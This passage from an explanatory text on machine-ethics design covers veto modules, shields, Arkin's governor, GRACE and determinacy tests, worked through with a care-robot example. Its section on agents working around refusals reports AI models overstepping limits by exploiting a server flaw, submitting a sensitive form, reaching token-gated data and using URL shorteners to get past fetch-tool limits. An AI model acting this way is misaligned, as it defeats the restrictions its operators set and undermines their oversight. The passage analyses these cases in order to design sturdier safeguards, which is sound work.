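A penalty changes the robot's behaviour only if it is larger than the gap in task value between the best forbidden action and the best permitted one. Here the gap is 6 − 4 = 2, but it can differ between states. If the phone line is down, the best permitted action is a reminder, worth 3, so the gap grows to 3 and a penalty of 3 leaves reminding and hiding tied. To make a penalty as strict as a ban, the designer has to know the largest gap in any state the robot might meet, which Nashed and colleagues call the price of morality.

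If the robot replans after a veto instead of waiting, the result is the same as with the filter. The proposer rules out hiding the medicine, moves to the next best action and reaches the tie between the daughter and the nurse. If it keeps a record of rejected proposals, it needs at most one more attempt than there are forbidden actions. Without that record, it will propose hiding the medicine again at the next step, and the robot will wait indefinitely.

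Designers still have a reason to check an action after the system has chosen it. A filter applied before the choice has to examine every available action, which is easy when there are only five. But a language model could write more messages than any program could examine, so the designer must either filter by broad type of action or check the finished message.

### Arkin's governor

Arkin's ethical governor is an early example of a veto that comes after the system chooses an action. His group prototyped it in a simulator and described it in 2009. It is named after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine running within set bounds.

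The governor sat between the part of a military robot that proposed actions and the hardware that carried them out. The constraints it stored were prohibitions, which came from the laws of war or the orders for a particular mission, and obligations, which came from the mission's orders. Changing a prohibition based on the laws of war required a special two-key permission. The governor blocked the use of force by default and allowed it only if the proposal broke no prohibition and at least one obligation required it.

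If a proposal failed either test, the governor replaced it with a null response, meaning the robot did not use force and continued its mission. The governor also sent the failed constraints to the robot's planner, which could look for another action. The design included a warning to the human operator about the possible violation. Each constraint had a plain-language description so that people could read why the governor had intervened.

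A null response suits this setting because a robot that holds its fire seldom wrongs anyone. The care robot has no equivalent action.

### When doing nothing is a safe fallback

A fallback is also an action, so the constraints apply to it. Waiting passes the rule against deception, but it would fail if the designer added a limit of 0.20 on the probability of serious harm. After a veto, the robot would then take an action that the same module would have rejected as a proposal. In the earlier notation, the fallback fₜ should lie in Permₜ in every state where a veto can occur.

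Doing nothing usually meets this condition when a machine can stop without leaving anyone in danger. A delivery robot standing at the side of a pavement harms nobody, but a car that stops in the fast lane may cause a crash, and a patient who goes without medicine may get worse. The length of the pause also matters. A module that checks each step separately may approve a hundred one-minute waits because each adds very little risk, and so approve a wait of more than an hour and a half.

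Here are four possible fallbacks after the module has vetoed hiding the medicine, still with deception as the only constraint:

| Fallback | What the care robot does | Probability of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | waits | 0.30 |
| Take a preset action | reminds the patient | 0.18 |
| Replan | calls the daughter or notifies the nurse | 0.06 |
| Ask a person | waits for an answer and acts on it | 0.30 if nobody answers |

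Asking a person can itself break a rule, even if it seems cautious. If the robot asks the nurse for permission to hide the medicine, the nurse learns about the missed dose. Once the designer restores the rule about confidences, the module should veto that question too. The robot could still ask the patient for consent to call someone.

A recent governor for a robot arm uses a preset fallback. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, have a small language model read a description of the task and estimate the probability that it is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

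R = 0.6 × P(unsafe) + 0.2 × (1 − largest probability) + 0.2 × variance of the probabilities

If R reaches a set threshold, the arm abandons the task and moves to a safe pose. The second term raises the score when the model is unsure, but the third partly offsets this because the variance of two probabilities is greatest when the model is confident.

The language model classified 2,039 of 2,782 descriptions correctly, or 73%. It accepted 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, about a third, and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones. The descriptions came from a general collection of moral examples, so the error rate on real robot tasks could be quite different. A safe pose cannot help when the classifier accepts an unacceptable description. No single pose is safe in every task either. An arm that moves boxes can let go and retract, but an arm that is helping a patient to stand cannot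 do that safely.

### Shields before and after the choice

In reinforcement learning, engineers usually call a veto module a shield. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an external filter that either restricts an agent's actions or corrects undesired ones. A restrictive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses at each step, as the normative supervisor did for Pac-Man. With a corrective shield, the agent chooses first, and the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one.

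Engineers derive a shield from a formal rule and a model of the environment. A program works out which states are safe, meaning that the agent can keep following the rule from there whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another safe state. It can therefore block an action that doesn't yet break the rule but would make a later violation unavoidable.

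Suppose the care robot must never run out of power away from its charging dock. At each step it either stays where it is or moves one room, and either way it uses one unit of charge. A state is safe if the robot has at least as many units of charge as its distance from the dock in rooms.

| Rooms from dock | Charge | Move away | Stay | Move towards dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | blocked | allowed | allowed |
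| 2 | 2 | blocked | blocked | allowed |

A module that looked only one step ahead would allow all six moves, since the robot still has some power after each. The shield blocks three because the robot could not return to the dock before its charge ran out. In the first row, for example, moving away leaves the robot three rooms from the dock with two units of charge.

In the second row, the shield forbids doing nothing and permits only a move towards the dock. If it acts before the agent chooses, that move is the only option on its list. If it acts after the agent chooses, it replaces any other proposed action with that move. The calculation that produces the veto therefore also supplies a fallback. A fixed null response would not work here, because doing nothing is forbidden. In the first row, moving away has two safe replacements, so the designer has to specify which one the shield uses.

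The position of the shield also affects learning. If a shield replaces an unsafe action but the training program records the original proposal, the agent learns that the unsafe action had a good result. To avoid this, the program should record the action the agent took, and it can also penalise the rejected proposal.

A shield's guarantee covers only the behavior its model allows for. If the model doesn't allow for an old battery sometimes losing two units in a step, the robot can obey this shield at every step and still run out of power in the hallway.

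### Correcting an action instead of refusing it

Some actions come in degrees, such as how fast to drive or how hard to grip. For these, a module can adjust the proposal instead of rejecting it. The mechanical conscience of Batzorig and colleagues is a filter of this kind. Given a proposal *p*, it returns the action *u* that minimises

(u − p)² + η × Ψ(u)

The first term is the squared distance from the proposal, so small corrections cost little. The second is a penalty for violating norms, and η sets how much that penalty counts. Each norm has a weight α and a function φ that is negative when the action violates the norm. The penalty adds up the violations:

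Ψ(u) = Σ α × max(0, −φ(u)), summed over all norms

Suppose the care robot proposes to pass the patient at 2 km/h in a room where the limit is 1 km/h. With this limit as the only norm and a weight of 1, the penalty is *u* − 1 for speeds above 1, and zero otherwise. If η is also 1, the filter minimises

(u − 2)² + (u − 1)

for speeds above the limit. The slope of this expression is 2(u − 2) + 1, which is zero at u = 1.5. The robot therefore slows down to 1.5 km/h and still breaks the limit. In general, the filter returns 2 − η/2 until that reaches 1, so η has to be at least 2 for the robot to comply. A larger η makes no further difference, because the penalty is already zero at the limit.

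The η needed for full compliance depends on the proposal. If the robot proposes 3 km/h, the filter returns 2 km/h when η is 2, but full compliance would need an η of 4. The filter has the same weakness as the penalty for deception, and it allows the largest violations when the proposals are worst.

Batzorig and colleagues say the correction goes only as far as necessary to restore acceptability, but under their formula the corrected action can still be unacceptable. They prove that a minimising action exists and that a stronger penalty never increases the expected total of violations, but neither result guarantees an acceptable action. A designer who needs the limit to hold can instead search only the acceptable actions for the one closest to the proposal. This version returns 1 km/h for every proposal above the limit, though it has no solution when no action is acceptable.

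The method also requires a measure of distance between actions, which is obvious for speeds. For the care robot's five options, someone would have to decide whether reminding the patient or notifying the nurse is closer to hiding the medicine.

Batzorig and colleagues also tried the filter on groups. Four simulated agents moved towards random goals in a shared space, over 200 runs:

| Penalties included | Time steps with agents too close | Tasks completed |
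|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| Each agent's own norms | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| Also distance between each pair | 3.1% | 92.2% |
| Also collective deadlock | 2.4% | 91.5% |

Correcting each agent by its own norms hardly helped, because the danger came from how close two agents were to each other. In a home with several robots, a separate veto module in each would miss the same kind of danger unless its rules covered the other robots. The framework also keeps a running total of violations, which Batzorig and colleagues call mechanical guilt. A human overseer can use it to notice many small violations that would each look harmless.

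### How GRACE divides the work

GRACE, the design by Jahn and colleagues, filters actions before the choice and checks again afterwards. Of its three modules, the Moral Module works out which types of action are permitted, the Decision-Making Module contains the original agent and acts as the proposer, and the Guard is the veto module. A Moral Advisor outside the system, perhaps a user, an expert committee or an agreed set of public rules, gives feedback on what the agent did.

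The Moral Module deals with types of action because moral reasons apply at that level. People have reasons to protect a patient's privacy, but no general reason to dial or not to dial a particular number. The Guard then has to check whether a concrete step, such as dialling that number, belongs to a permitted type, such as reporting a risk. Jahn and colleagues accept that this check may be only probabilistic when a step's effects are uncertain.

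The Moral Module reasons with defeasible rules, following the philosopher John Horty. What Jahn and colleagues call a reason theory consists of facts that can count as reasons, rules that link each fact to a type of action, and a ranking that settles some of the conflicts between rules. Their example is an invented therapy assistant built on a language model. It starts with two rules:

- δ₁: information is private ⇒ protect it
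- δ₂: the patient expresses a wish ⇒ follow it (δ₂ is stronger than δ₁)

A patient with depression tells the assistant that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. δ₁ applies because the patient's location is private, but δ₂ does not because the patient has not expressed a wish. The only permitted type of action is therefore to protect the location. The proposer cannot usefully alert the emergency services without revealing where the patient is, so it does nothing. The Guard confirms that doing nothing reveals no private information and allows it.

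The Moral Advisor now objects. Its feedback always states what the agent did, what type of action was expected and why. In this case the agent idled, it should have reported the risk, and the reason is that the harm was foreseeable. The Moral Module first works out which module was at fault. If reporting had already been the only permitted type, the fault would lie with the proposer and the Guard, and it would pass the feedback on to them. Here its own rules were incomplete, so it adds one:

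- δ₃: harm is foreseeable ⇒ report the risk (δ₃ is stronger than δ₁)

The new rule outranks every rule that applied in the criticised case, which means only δ₁.

Later the patient sends the same message and adds a request not to intervene. All three rules now apply. δ₃ defeats δ₁, so privacy no longer prevents a report. But δ₂ supports following the patient's wish, δ₃ supports reporting the risk, and they are not ranked against each other. The Moral Module therefore permits both types of action and leaves the decision to the proposer. The proposer decides to call for help. The Guard would reject the call if the number did not belong to an emergency service.

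This is the weakest part of the design. GRACE is meant to separate moral questions from the pursuit of the task, yet it leaves the hardest moral question in the example to the module that pursues the task. Jahn and colleagues suggest that this module, the proposer, could estimate how real the risk is and how likely an intervention is to succeed. Both are relevant, but they also allow the proposer to consider its own objective. A proposer trained to prolong conversations might respect the patient's wish because a report would end the session, and the Guard would approve that choice as readily as a decision to report.

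The gap also depends on the order in which cases arrive. If the message with the request had come first, before δ₃ existed, both δ₁ and δ₂ would have applied and the assistant would again have done nothing. The adviser's feedback would then have placed δ₃ above both, leaving no conflict for the proposer to settle, even though the adviser's opinion was the same.

A simple fix would be to consult the Moral Advisor before acting whenever two applicable rules conflict and neither outranks the other. In the published design, the Advisor comments only afterwards, which may be too late for this patient. Jahn and colleagues mention that a more advanced version might have the Advisor resolve disagreements among the modules about what a norm means. The designer still needs a default for when nobody is available at short notice, and calling for help is easier to defend than leaving the decision to the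 proposer.

The Guard's test requires an action to belong to at least one permitted type. Requiring it to belong to every type would rule out all actions when two duties conflict, but the weaker test lets too much through when the duties are compatible. Suppose the Moral Module sends the care robot's Guard two types of action, keeping the confidence and being honest with the patient. Hiding the medicine keeps the confidence, so it passes a literal reading of the test even though it isn't honest with the patient. An implementation should combine compatible duties into one requirement before the Guard applies them.

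### The prototypes

Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), presents the first prototype of such a reason-based agent. In a simulated world where a narrow bridge connects two shores, the agent has to deliver a package from the northern shore to the southern one. People walk around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent rescues them. The agent can also knock people off the bridge by colliding with them.

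The agent learns two rules. A person on the bridge is a reason not to push anyone in, and a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue. Dargasz proposes enforcing the first rule with shielding, because that only requires removing certain moves. A rescue requires the agent to reach the person and pull them out, so a neural network learns that skill as a separate task. The agent's feedback came from another program with fixed rules, which stood in for the human judge. In initial tests, the agent learned from this feedback and acted on the obligations it inferred, but the tests also exposed limitations.

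The agent can also learn which duty takes priority when it cannot fulfil both. According to Dargasz, an agent that ranks rescue higher, and so pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, is arguably reasoning soundly. But the ranking alone does not account for how likely the rescue is to succeed or whether the person on the bridge can swim. In this world nobody can get out of the water unaided, so the push would leave a second person needing rescue.

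In January 2026 Dargasz released code for GRACE's reinforcement-learning and language-model prototypes. Jahn and colleagues cite the prototypes as evidence that the design is feasible and are developing a full open-source version. Their paper gives no performance figures for either prototype.

### When the agent works around a refusal

A veto stops one action, and the agent then chooses again. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published examples of how this can go wrong with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action:

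- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using URL shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages

Most of these cases were examples of what Anthropic calls persistence, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. When Claude could not finish a task as given, it went around the restriction instead of stopping. We can't tell from these cases how often Claude stops when it should, because Anthropic collected only the failures. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

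Replanning after a veto gave the care robot its lowest risk, but a new plan can be a workaround that fails to respect what the rule protects. After the veto on hiding the medicine in food, the robot could notify the nurse without deceiving the patient, whereas dissolving the medicine in the patient's tea would still be deceptive. If the designer wrote the rule as "do not put medicine in food", the module would allow both plans.

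A shortened URL may pass a tool that checks the address an agent submits, even if it leads to a page the tool would have blocked. A veto module is harder to evade if it checks the predicted effect of an action. Recording each refusal and its reason in the agent's internal state also helps, because the module can then compare later proposals with the rejected one. GRACE allows for part of this, since the Moral Module can send the proposer a justification along with the permitted types.

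According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. The summary adds that Anthropic relies on several layers of defence, including alignment training and classifiers, because ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use.

Microsoft has addressed the same problem with a rule for the model itself. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, written for the company's own models, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the code also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training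 when it published it.

Such a rule would stop the care robot from turning to the tea, but it does not specify what the robot should do after failing. If the robot stops trying to give the dose and tells no one, the patient faces the 0.30 risk of waiting. Notifying the nurse reduces that risk to 0.06. A rule that requires a machine to accept failure should therefore also specify whom the machine informs, as Arkin's design did with its notices to the planner and the operator.

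### Whether a veto can make an agent help

Critics can object that a veto can only block actions. A robot that always waits deceives nobody and discloses nothing, so a module that enforces only the rules against deception and disclosure will never intervene, however ill the patient becomes. The therapy assistant's Guard allowed idling for the same reason. Arkin's obligations do not answer the objection, because the governor checked them only after another part of the robot proposed using force.

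The objection is correct for a module that only prohibits particular acts and falls back on doing nothing. But a module can also veto waiting. Suppose the care robot has a limit of 0.20 on the probability of serious harm, and its preset fallback is to remind the patient. If the proposer always suggests waiting, which has a 0.30 probability of serious harm, the module will reject the suggestion and the robot will give the reminder, which has a probability of 0.18. With a limit of 0.10, the reminder would also fail, and the fallback would have to be a call to the nurse or the daughter. In both cases the robot helps the patient even though its proposer only suggested waiting.

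The help then comes from the fallback, which someone has to build. A reminder is easy to program in advance, but pulling a person out of a river is a skill, so Dargasz gives the rescue to a trained network and uses the shield only to ban pushing.

Many duties to help also have no definite moment of violation. A robot that must notify the nurse "at some point" can postpone the call at every step without ever breaking the rule. Engineers call this kind of requirement a liveness property. A violation of a safety property, by contrast, occurs at an identifiable step, so a veto module can check for it.

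The module can enforce the duty once it has a deadline. Suppose the patient must take the missed dose within 120 minutes, and the nurse needs 40 minutes to arrive and give it, so the robot must call by minute 80. From that point the module can veto waiting, much as the shield blocked the robot from staying put once it had only enough charge to reach the dock. If the nurse doesn't answer, the module can keep vetoing waiting, but either the proposer has to suggest calling the on-call doctor or someone has to have specified that option in advance.

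## Checking whether one action, several or none remain

If the veto module rejects waiting and the proposer has nothing else to suggest, the robot has no acceptable action left. Designers can search for such states before anyone switches the robot on. The same search shows where the rules leave several actions open. For each state *b* that the robot can reach, the test goes through three steps and counts the actions that survive:

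1. Apply the hard constraints. H(b) contains the available actions that pass all of them.
2. Apply the ranked constraints. R(b) contains the actions in H(b) that no other action in H(b) beats.
3. If R(b) contains more than one action, apply the tie-breaker.

| What remains in the state | What the specification does there |
|---|---|
| One action | selects that action |
| Several actions, each with a fixed probability | fixes the odds, as a coin toss would |
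| Several actions and no rule for choosing | leaves the choice to some other part of the machine |
| No action | gives no acceptable instruction |

A specification is underdetermined if any reachable state falls in one of the last two rows. Such states are easy to overlook because the machine still does something. A program typically takes the first of two equal actions in a list, and it may crash, repeat its last command or stand still if the list is empty.

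### Counting the care robot's actions

Suppose the care robot's specification covers deception, confidentiality and the probability of serious harm. Small changes to it greatly affect how many actions remain. In this table, task value breaks ties.

| Specification | After hard constraints | After ranking | After tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three hard, harm at most 0.10 | none | none | none |
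| Deception hard, harm limit of 0.10 ranked above confidence | wait, remind, daughter, nurse | daughter, nurse | daughter, nurse |
| All three hard, harm at most 0.20 | remind | remind | remind |
| All three hard, harm at most 0.35 | wait, remind | wait, remind | remind |

With a risk limit of 0.10, the two actions that break no other rule are too risky, and the three that are safe enough break a confidence or deceive. Each rule is reasonable on its own, and only counting the permitted actions shows that no action satisfies all three. If all three rules are hard, no action passes with a limit below 0.18, only the reminder passes from 0.18 up to 0.30, and both the reminder and waiting pass at 0.30 or above. The person who sets the limit may not know that the result changes only at these two values.

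Ranking ensures that at least one action remains, but the daughter and the nurse are still tied. If the designer adds a coin toss, each gets a probability of one half and the specification is complete.

If a designer gives two constraints the same rank, Baum and colleagues keep only the actions that every top-ranked principle permits. In a footnote, they mention a looser option, which keeps any action that at least one of those principles permits. Suppose the care robot has already excluded deception, and confidentiality and the harm limit of 0.10 have equal rank. Confidentiality permits only waiting and reminding, while the harm limit permits only calling the daughter and notifying the nurse. The strict method then leaves no actions, while the looser one leaves all four. GRACE produced the looser result when its therapy assistant had unranked reasons both to report a risk and to respect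 the patient's wish.

Probabilities can also come from the proposer. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's choice as a set of probabilities over actions. When the shield rejects a choice, it usually deletes the unsafe actions and rescales the rest. If the care robot's proposer gave hiding the medicine 0.5, the daughter 0.3 and the nurse 0.2, deleting the deception would leave the daughter with 0.6 and the nurse with 0.4. If the proposer had given hiding the medicine a probability of 1, nothing would be left to rescale, so the shield would give every safe action an equal chance. If the only rule were the one against deception, the robot would then wait one time in four. The specification determines the probabilities in both cases, but nobody has argued that they are good ones.

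### States that lead to dead ends

Counting the permitted actions in one state can miss a later state that has none. Under the specification with three hard rules and a harm limit of 0.20, the robot's only permitted action is to remind the patient. Suppose that 60% of patients refuse the reminder and then face a 0.30 probability of serious harm, while those who take the medicine are safe. The average probability of harm is 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18, the figure in the robot's list, which is within the limit. But after a refusal, another reminder is useless, waiting exceeds the limit, and the other actions break a confidence or deceive. The robot therefore has no permitted action in 60% of cases after the reminder.

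Alcaraz warns that if a supervisor filters only the current step, the learning agent may choose a legal action that later makes a violation unavoidable. The standard remedy is to work backwards. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) first keep every action whose possible results all satisfy the rule. They then list the situations that have no such action, remove any earlier action that could lead to one of them, and repeat until nothing changes. For the care robot, this removes the reminder, because the patient might refuse it, and leaves no permitted action in the first state either.

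That result is correct for hard rules that must hold whatever happens, but it does not help the patient. Ranking the harm limit above confidentiality gives a more sensible policy. The robot reminds the patient first, since this breaks neither rule, and calls the daughter or the nurse only after the patient refuses.

The test also has to count the remaining actions separately for each history, because what the robot may do now can depend on what happened earlier. Cano and colleagues give the example of a car near a wall. A position is harmless if the car is parked there, but a collision is unavoidable if the car arrives at the same position too fast to brake in time. They prove that a shield for a limit on acceleration must store the last two positions, and one for a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, must store the last three. A test that used only the current position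 would give the same count for the parked car and the moving one, although the correct counts differ.

For large rulebooks, a program can look for conflicts without listing every state. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules, which have the form "when this happens, do that, unless". An assistive robot, for example, should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. The tool translates the rules into logic and uses a solver to check whether any situation triggers a rule and makes a violation inevitable. In one such situation, a smoke alarm goes off, which requires a call to the emergency services, while a person is on the floor and has not agreed to a call.

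In a preliminary study, eight people from fields such as law, medicine, philosophy and engineering wrote 233 rules with an earlier version of the tool, which found 40 problems. Problems can be conflicts, redundant rules, rules that still allow something undesirable, or rules that block something desirable. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends settling conflicts first, because the later checks leave out any situation in which the rules contradict each other. The tool doesn't check for ties, so it would find the care robot's empty state but not the choice between the daughter and the nurse.

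### Formal Raising

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, October 2026) proposes a decision procedure that reports ties between actions. Each ethical property has a priority and a test for whether an action violates it, and a short C program compares the actions. The name comes from the idea that a language model should acquire values throughout its training instead of in a final step. Drechsler and Plump want explicit, checkable properties to be part of that process.

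For each priority level Π, the program counts violations:

V_Π(a) = number of properties at priority Π that action *a* violates

The program then compares two actions' violation counts from the highest level downwards. At the first level where the counts differ, the action with fewer violations wins. An action that violates a hard property loses to any action that does not, whatever the other counts. If the counts match at every level, the program returns zero, meaning the specification does not rank either action above the other.

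Their illustrative priorities include 90 for avoiding serious harm, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. Here are the care robot's violations if "serious harm" means a probability above 0.10 and no property is hard:

| Action | Harm (90) | Truthfulness (50) | Privacy (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remind the patient | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Call the daughter | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Notify the nurse | 0 | 0 | 1 |
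| Hide the medicine in food | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The program eliminates waiting and reminding at level 90 and hiding the medicine at level 50. The daughter and nurse options match at every level, so the program reports a tie.

Nobody has to write an exception such as "confidences may be broken to prevent harm", because it follows from comparing separate properties. In the paper's example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100), and lying violates truthfulness (priority 50). The program selects the lie and names priority 100 as decisive. It still records the lie as a violation, so a reviewer can tell whether a chosen action violates nothing or is only the least bad option available.

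Because each property is either violated or not, a stricter limit can have perverse effects. If the harm limit drops from 0.10 to 0.05, hiding the medicine becomes the only action within it, so the program selects the deception. Making truthfulness a hard constraint prevents this, but the four remaining actions all break the harm limit. They are then equal at level 90, so privacy decides and leaves waiting and reminding. With task value as the tie-breaker, the robot gives a reminder, which has a risk of 0.18. Under the looser limit it made a call, which has a risk of 0.06. Drechsler and Plump mention quantitative risk as a possible extension, and this case is a good reason to add it.

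Drechsler and Plump also want the framework to report when every action violates a hard property, but the comparison routine they print does not do this by itself. If both actions violate hard properties, it still ranks them by priority. With all three of the care robot's rules hard and a limit of 0.10, it would again prefer the daughter and the nurse, though both are forbidden. A separate check has to report the violation before the robot acts on the winner.

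After a tie, a higher layer can ask a person, add a property or choose by a goal unrelated to ethics. Drechsler and Plump object to hiding the tie behind an arbitrary rule, since the output would then look more certain than the underlying ethics. They treat ties as useful for training, because a tie marks where the current properties do not distinguish between behaviours. In the care robot's tie, for example, the table omits that a nurse has a professional duty of secrecy and can give the medicine. A property favouring disclosure to people bound by secrecy would select the nurse.

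### Five rescue agents with one planner

An experiment in *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, September 2026) shows how much behaviour a constraint can leave open. Five agents built on the same planner each attempted the same 1,000 simulated rescues on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, five hazard zones and a safe haven. A user assigned the agent one victim. The agent could carry two people, and any victim still waiting after 45 time units was lost. The only norm was to stay out of the hazard zones.

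The agents differed only in the rules that let them change their plan on the way. In one version of the test, crossing a hazard broke the norm but cost no extra time:

| Design | Rescues others on the way | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned rescue completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no | 100% |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | no | 63.3% |
| Deontic | no | yes | no | 81.1% |
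| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 81.1% |

The last three designs never entered a hazard zone, so norm violations alone don't distinguish them. However, the utilitarian-deontic agent failed its assigned victim in about half the runs, compared with fewer than one in five for the dutiful agent, which made a detour only if it could still reach the assigned victim in time. The dutiful agent also rescued more people overall, averaging 1.54 against 1.36.

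The formula that guides the detours explains much of this. An agent gains 100 points for each victim it has rescued and 50 for each it is carrying. It loses 100 for each death and one for each unit of time, plus a penalty for hazards. The 50 points for a pick-up will usually outweigh the points lost to a few steps of travel. The formula has no term specific to the assigned victim. It also covers only the time until the agent picks up the extra person, so if the assigned victim dies later because of the detour, that death does not count against the detour.

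Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate dimension of moral behaviour. Their results support this, but some of the gap between the dutiful agent and the utilitarian-deontic agent may exist because only the dutiful agent was limited to one extra rescue per mission. Running both agents with the same limit would show whether it does.

In the other version of the test, each step into a hazard added five time units. The amoral agent's completion rate fell to 72.6%, below the deontic agent's 81.3%, because the short route was now often slower. The dutiful agent stayed at 81.2%. An agent that obeys a norm can therefore do better or worse at its task than one that ignores it, depending on facts outside the norm, such as how much hazards slow the agent down.

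### Leaving freedom on purpose

Engineers who build shields usually want several actions to remain. They aim for least-restrictive supervision, in which the shield guarantees safety and interferes with the agent as little as possible. In the framework of Cano and colleagues, a shield gives the agent a set of permitted actions after each history, and that set must never be empty along any path the shield allows. The best shield is the maximally permissive one, which forbids an action only when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. The agent then chooses among the permitted actions according to its training.

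This division of labour lets one shield serve many agents, but the designer still has to specify which permitted action replaces a rejected one. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves this choice to the implementation, and its agent takes the permitted action with the highest learned value.

When a rule allows some probability of harm, there may be more than one possible set of permitted actions. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can then be both safe and maximally permissive. Their proof uses a small example that can be pictured as two rooms. An agent is equally likely to enter the left or the right room. In each room, a risky action always leads to a bad outcome and a cautious one never does. The overall probability of a bad outcome must not exceed 0.5.

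- An agent that takes the risk only in the left room meets the limit.
- So does an agent that takes the risk only in the right room.
- An agent that takes the risk in both rooms always ends badly.

The shield has information only about the room the agent is in, not about what the agent would have done in the other. If it allows the risk in both rooms, it lets the third agent through. If it blocks the risk in either room, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit. A safe shield therefore has to favour one room or split the allowance between them, and the limit of 0.5 doesn't determine which. A cap on the care robot's total risk over a month would raise the same problem, because someone would have to decide on which days the robot may take those risks.

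Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if making it more permissive would break its guarantee. One problem generally has many saturated shields, so the determinacy test should record which shield the designer chose and how many actions that shield leaves.

### The case for and against fixing behaviour

The main arguments for selecting a single action are predictability and accountability. Besides guarantees, Baum and colleagues want explanations that let a person work out independently what the robot will do. They point to the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which even experts struggled to understand the cars' software. Investigators need to tell deliberate misconduct from a fault. If the specification selects one action in each state and the robot did something else, there was a fault or someone interfered. But if the specification left four actions open, the robot's choice among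 them is not evidence of either.

Predictability also has a drawback, since people can exploit any fixed rule whose inputs they control. In Baum and colleagues' hospital scenario, the robot does not receive the priority of a patient's request, because patients could always claim the highest priority to get served first.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that a machine whose ethical decisions are completely predictable and controlled is not an explicit ethical agent, because it has no autonomy with respect to the constraints. They think this autonomy is worth having because most important norms are vague and depend on context. Their example is a self-driving car that can greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident by breaking a traffic rule. People who expect it to do so are relying on its judgement. A developer could then guarantee only that the car will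 always take certain considerations into account, not what it will decide.

This argument concerns unpredictable compliance, which is different from an open choice among acceptable actions. Under the formal definition, an implicit agent may have several permitted actions, provided that they are ethically equivalent. A care robot that tosses a coin between two equally good calls makes an unpredictable choice but is still implicit, because it is certain to comply, so adding randomness does not turn a machine into an ethical reasoner. The objection is convincing only where the designers cannot write an adequate rule, and in those cases the determinacy test would reveal either a gap or a rule that someone made up to fill it.

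Kant held a related view, that responsibility arises only when circumstances do not determine what an agent does. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) mentions this view but sets it aside. It uses constructed trolley cases to make a more technical point. In one case, a computer-controlled device faces two choices, one of them clearly better, but cannot in general recognise which. A specification can therefore select exactly one action even though no program can reliably find it.

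These positions conflict less than they appear to. Accountability requires people to know which actions the machine will never take and how it chooses among the others. An undocumented preference in the proposer doesn't meet this requirement, but a coin toss does if the robot records the result, because investigators can then replay the decision.

### Dilemmas and incomparable options

An empty set of actions may mean that the rules are badly written, or that the situation offers no acceptable action. Philosophers call the second case a genuine moral dilemma and disagree about whether any exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* discusses the best-known example, Sophie's choice. A guard tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will be killed, and says that both will die if she refuses. A single moral precept, to save her child, obliges her to save each of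 them, but she cannot save both.

The argument against genuine dilemmas is that they lead to a contradiction. Suppose the care robot ought to keep the confidence and ought to get help, but cannot do both. Two common principles are that an agent that ought to do each of two things ought to do both together, and that an agent can do whatever it ought to do. They imply that the robot can do both, which contradicts the case. Nair (2015), in *Moral dilemmas*, concludes that anyone who accepts dilemmas must give up one of two such principles. The argument for dilemmas appeals to guilt. Guilt is appropriate only if a person ought to have acted otherwise, and in some hard cases it seems appropriate whatever the person does. An opponent can reply that the fitting emotion is regret, which does not imply wrongdoing.

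A designer does not have to settle this debate, but must distinguish between the two kinds of empty set. Two hard rules, each saying "do not let this child die", would leave Sophie with no permitted action. If a program counts violations instead, refusing results in two violations and choosing either child results in one, so two options remain. This is an improvement because refusing is plainly worse. For the care robot with a harm limit of 0.10, the designer should first question the limit.

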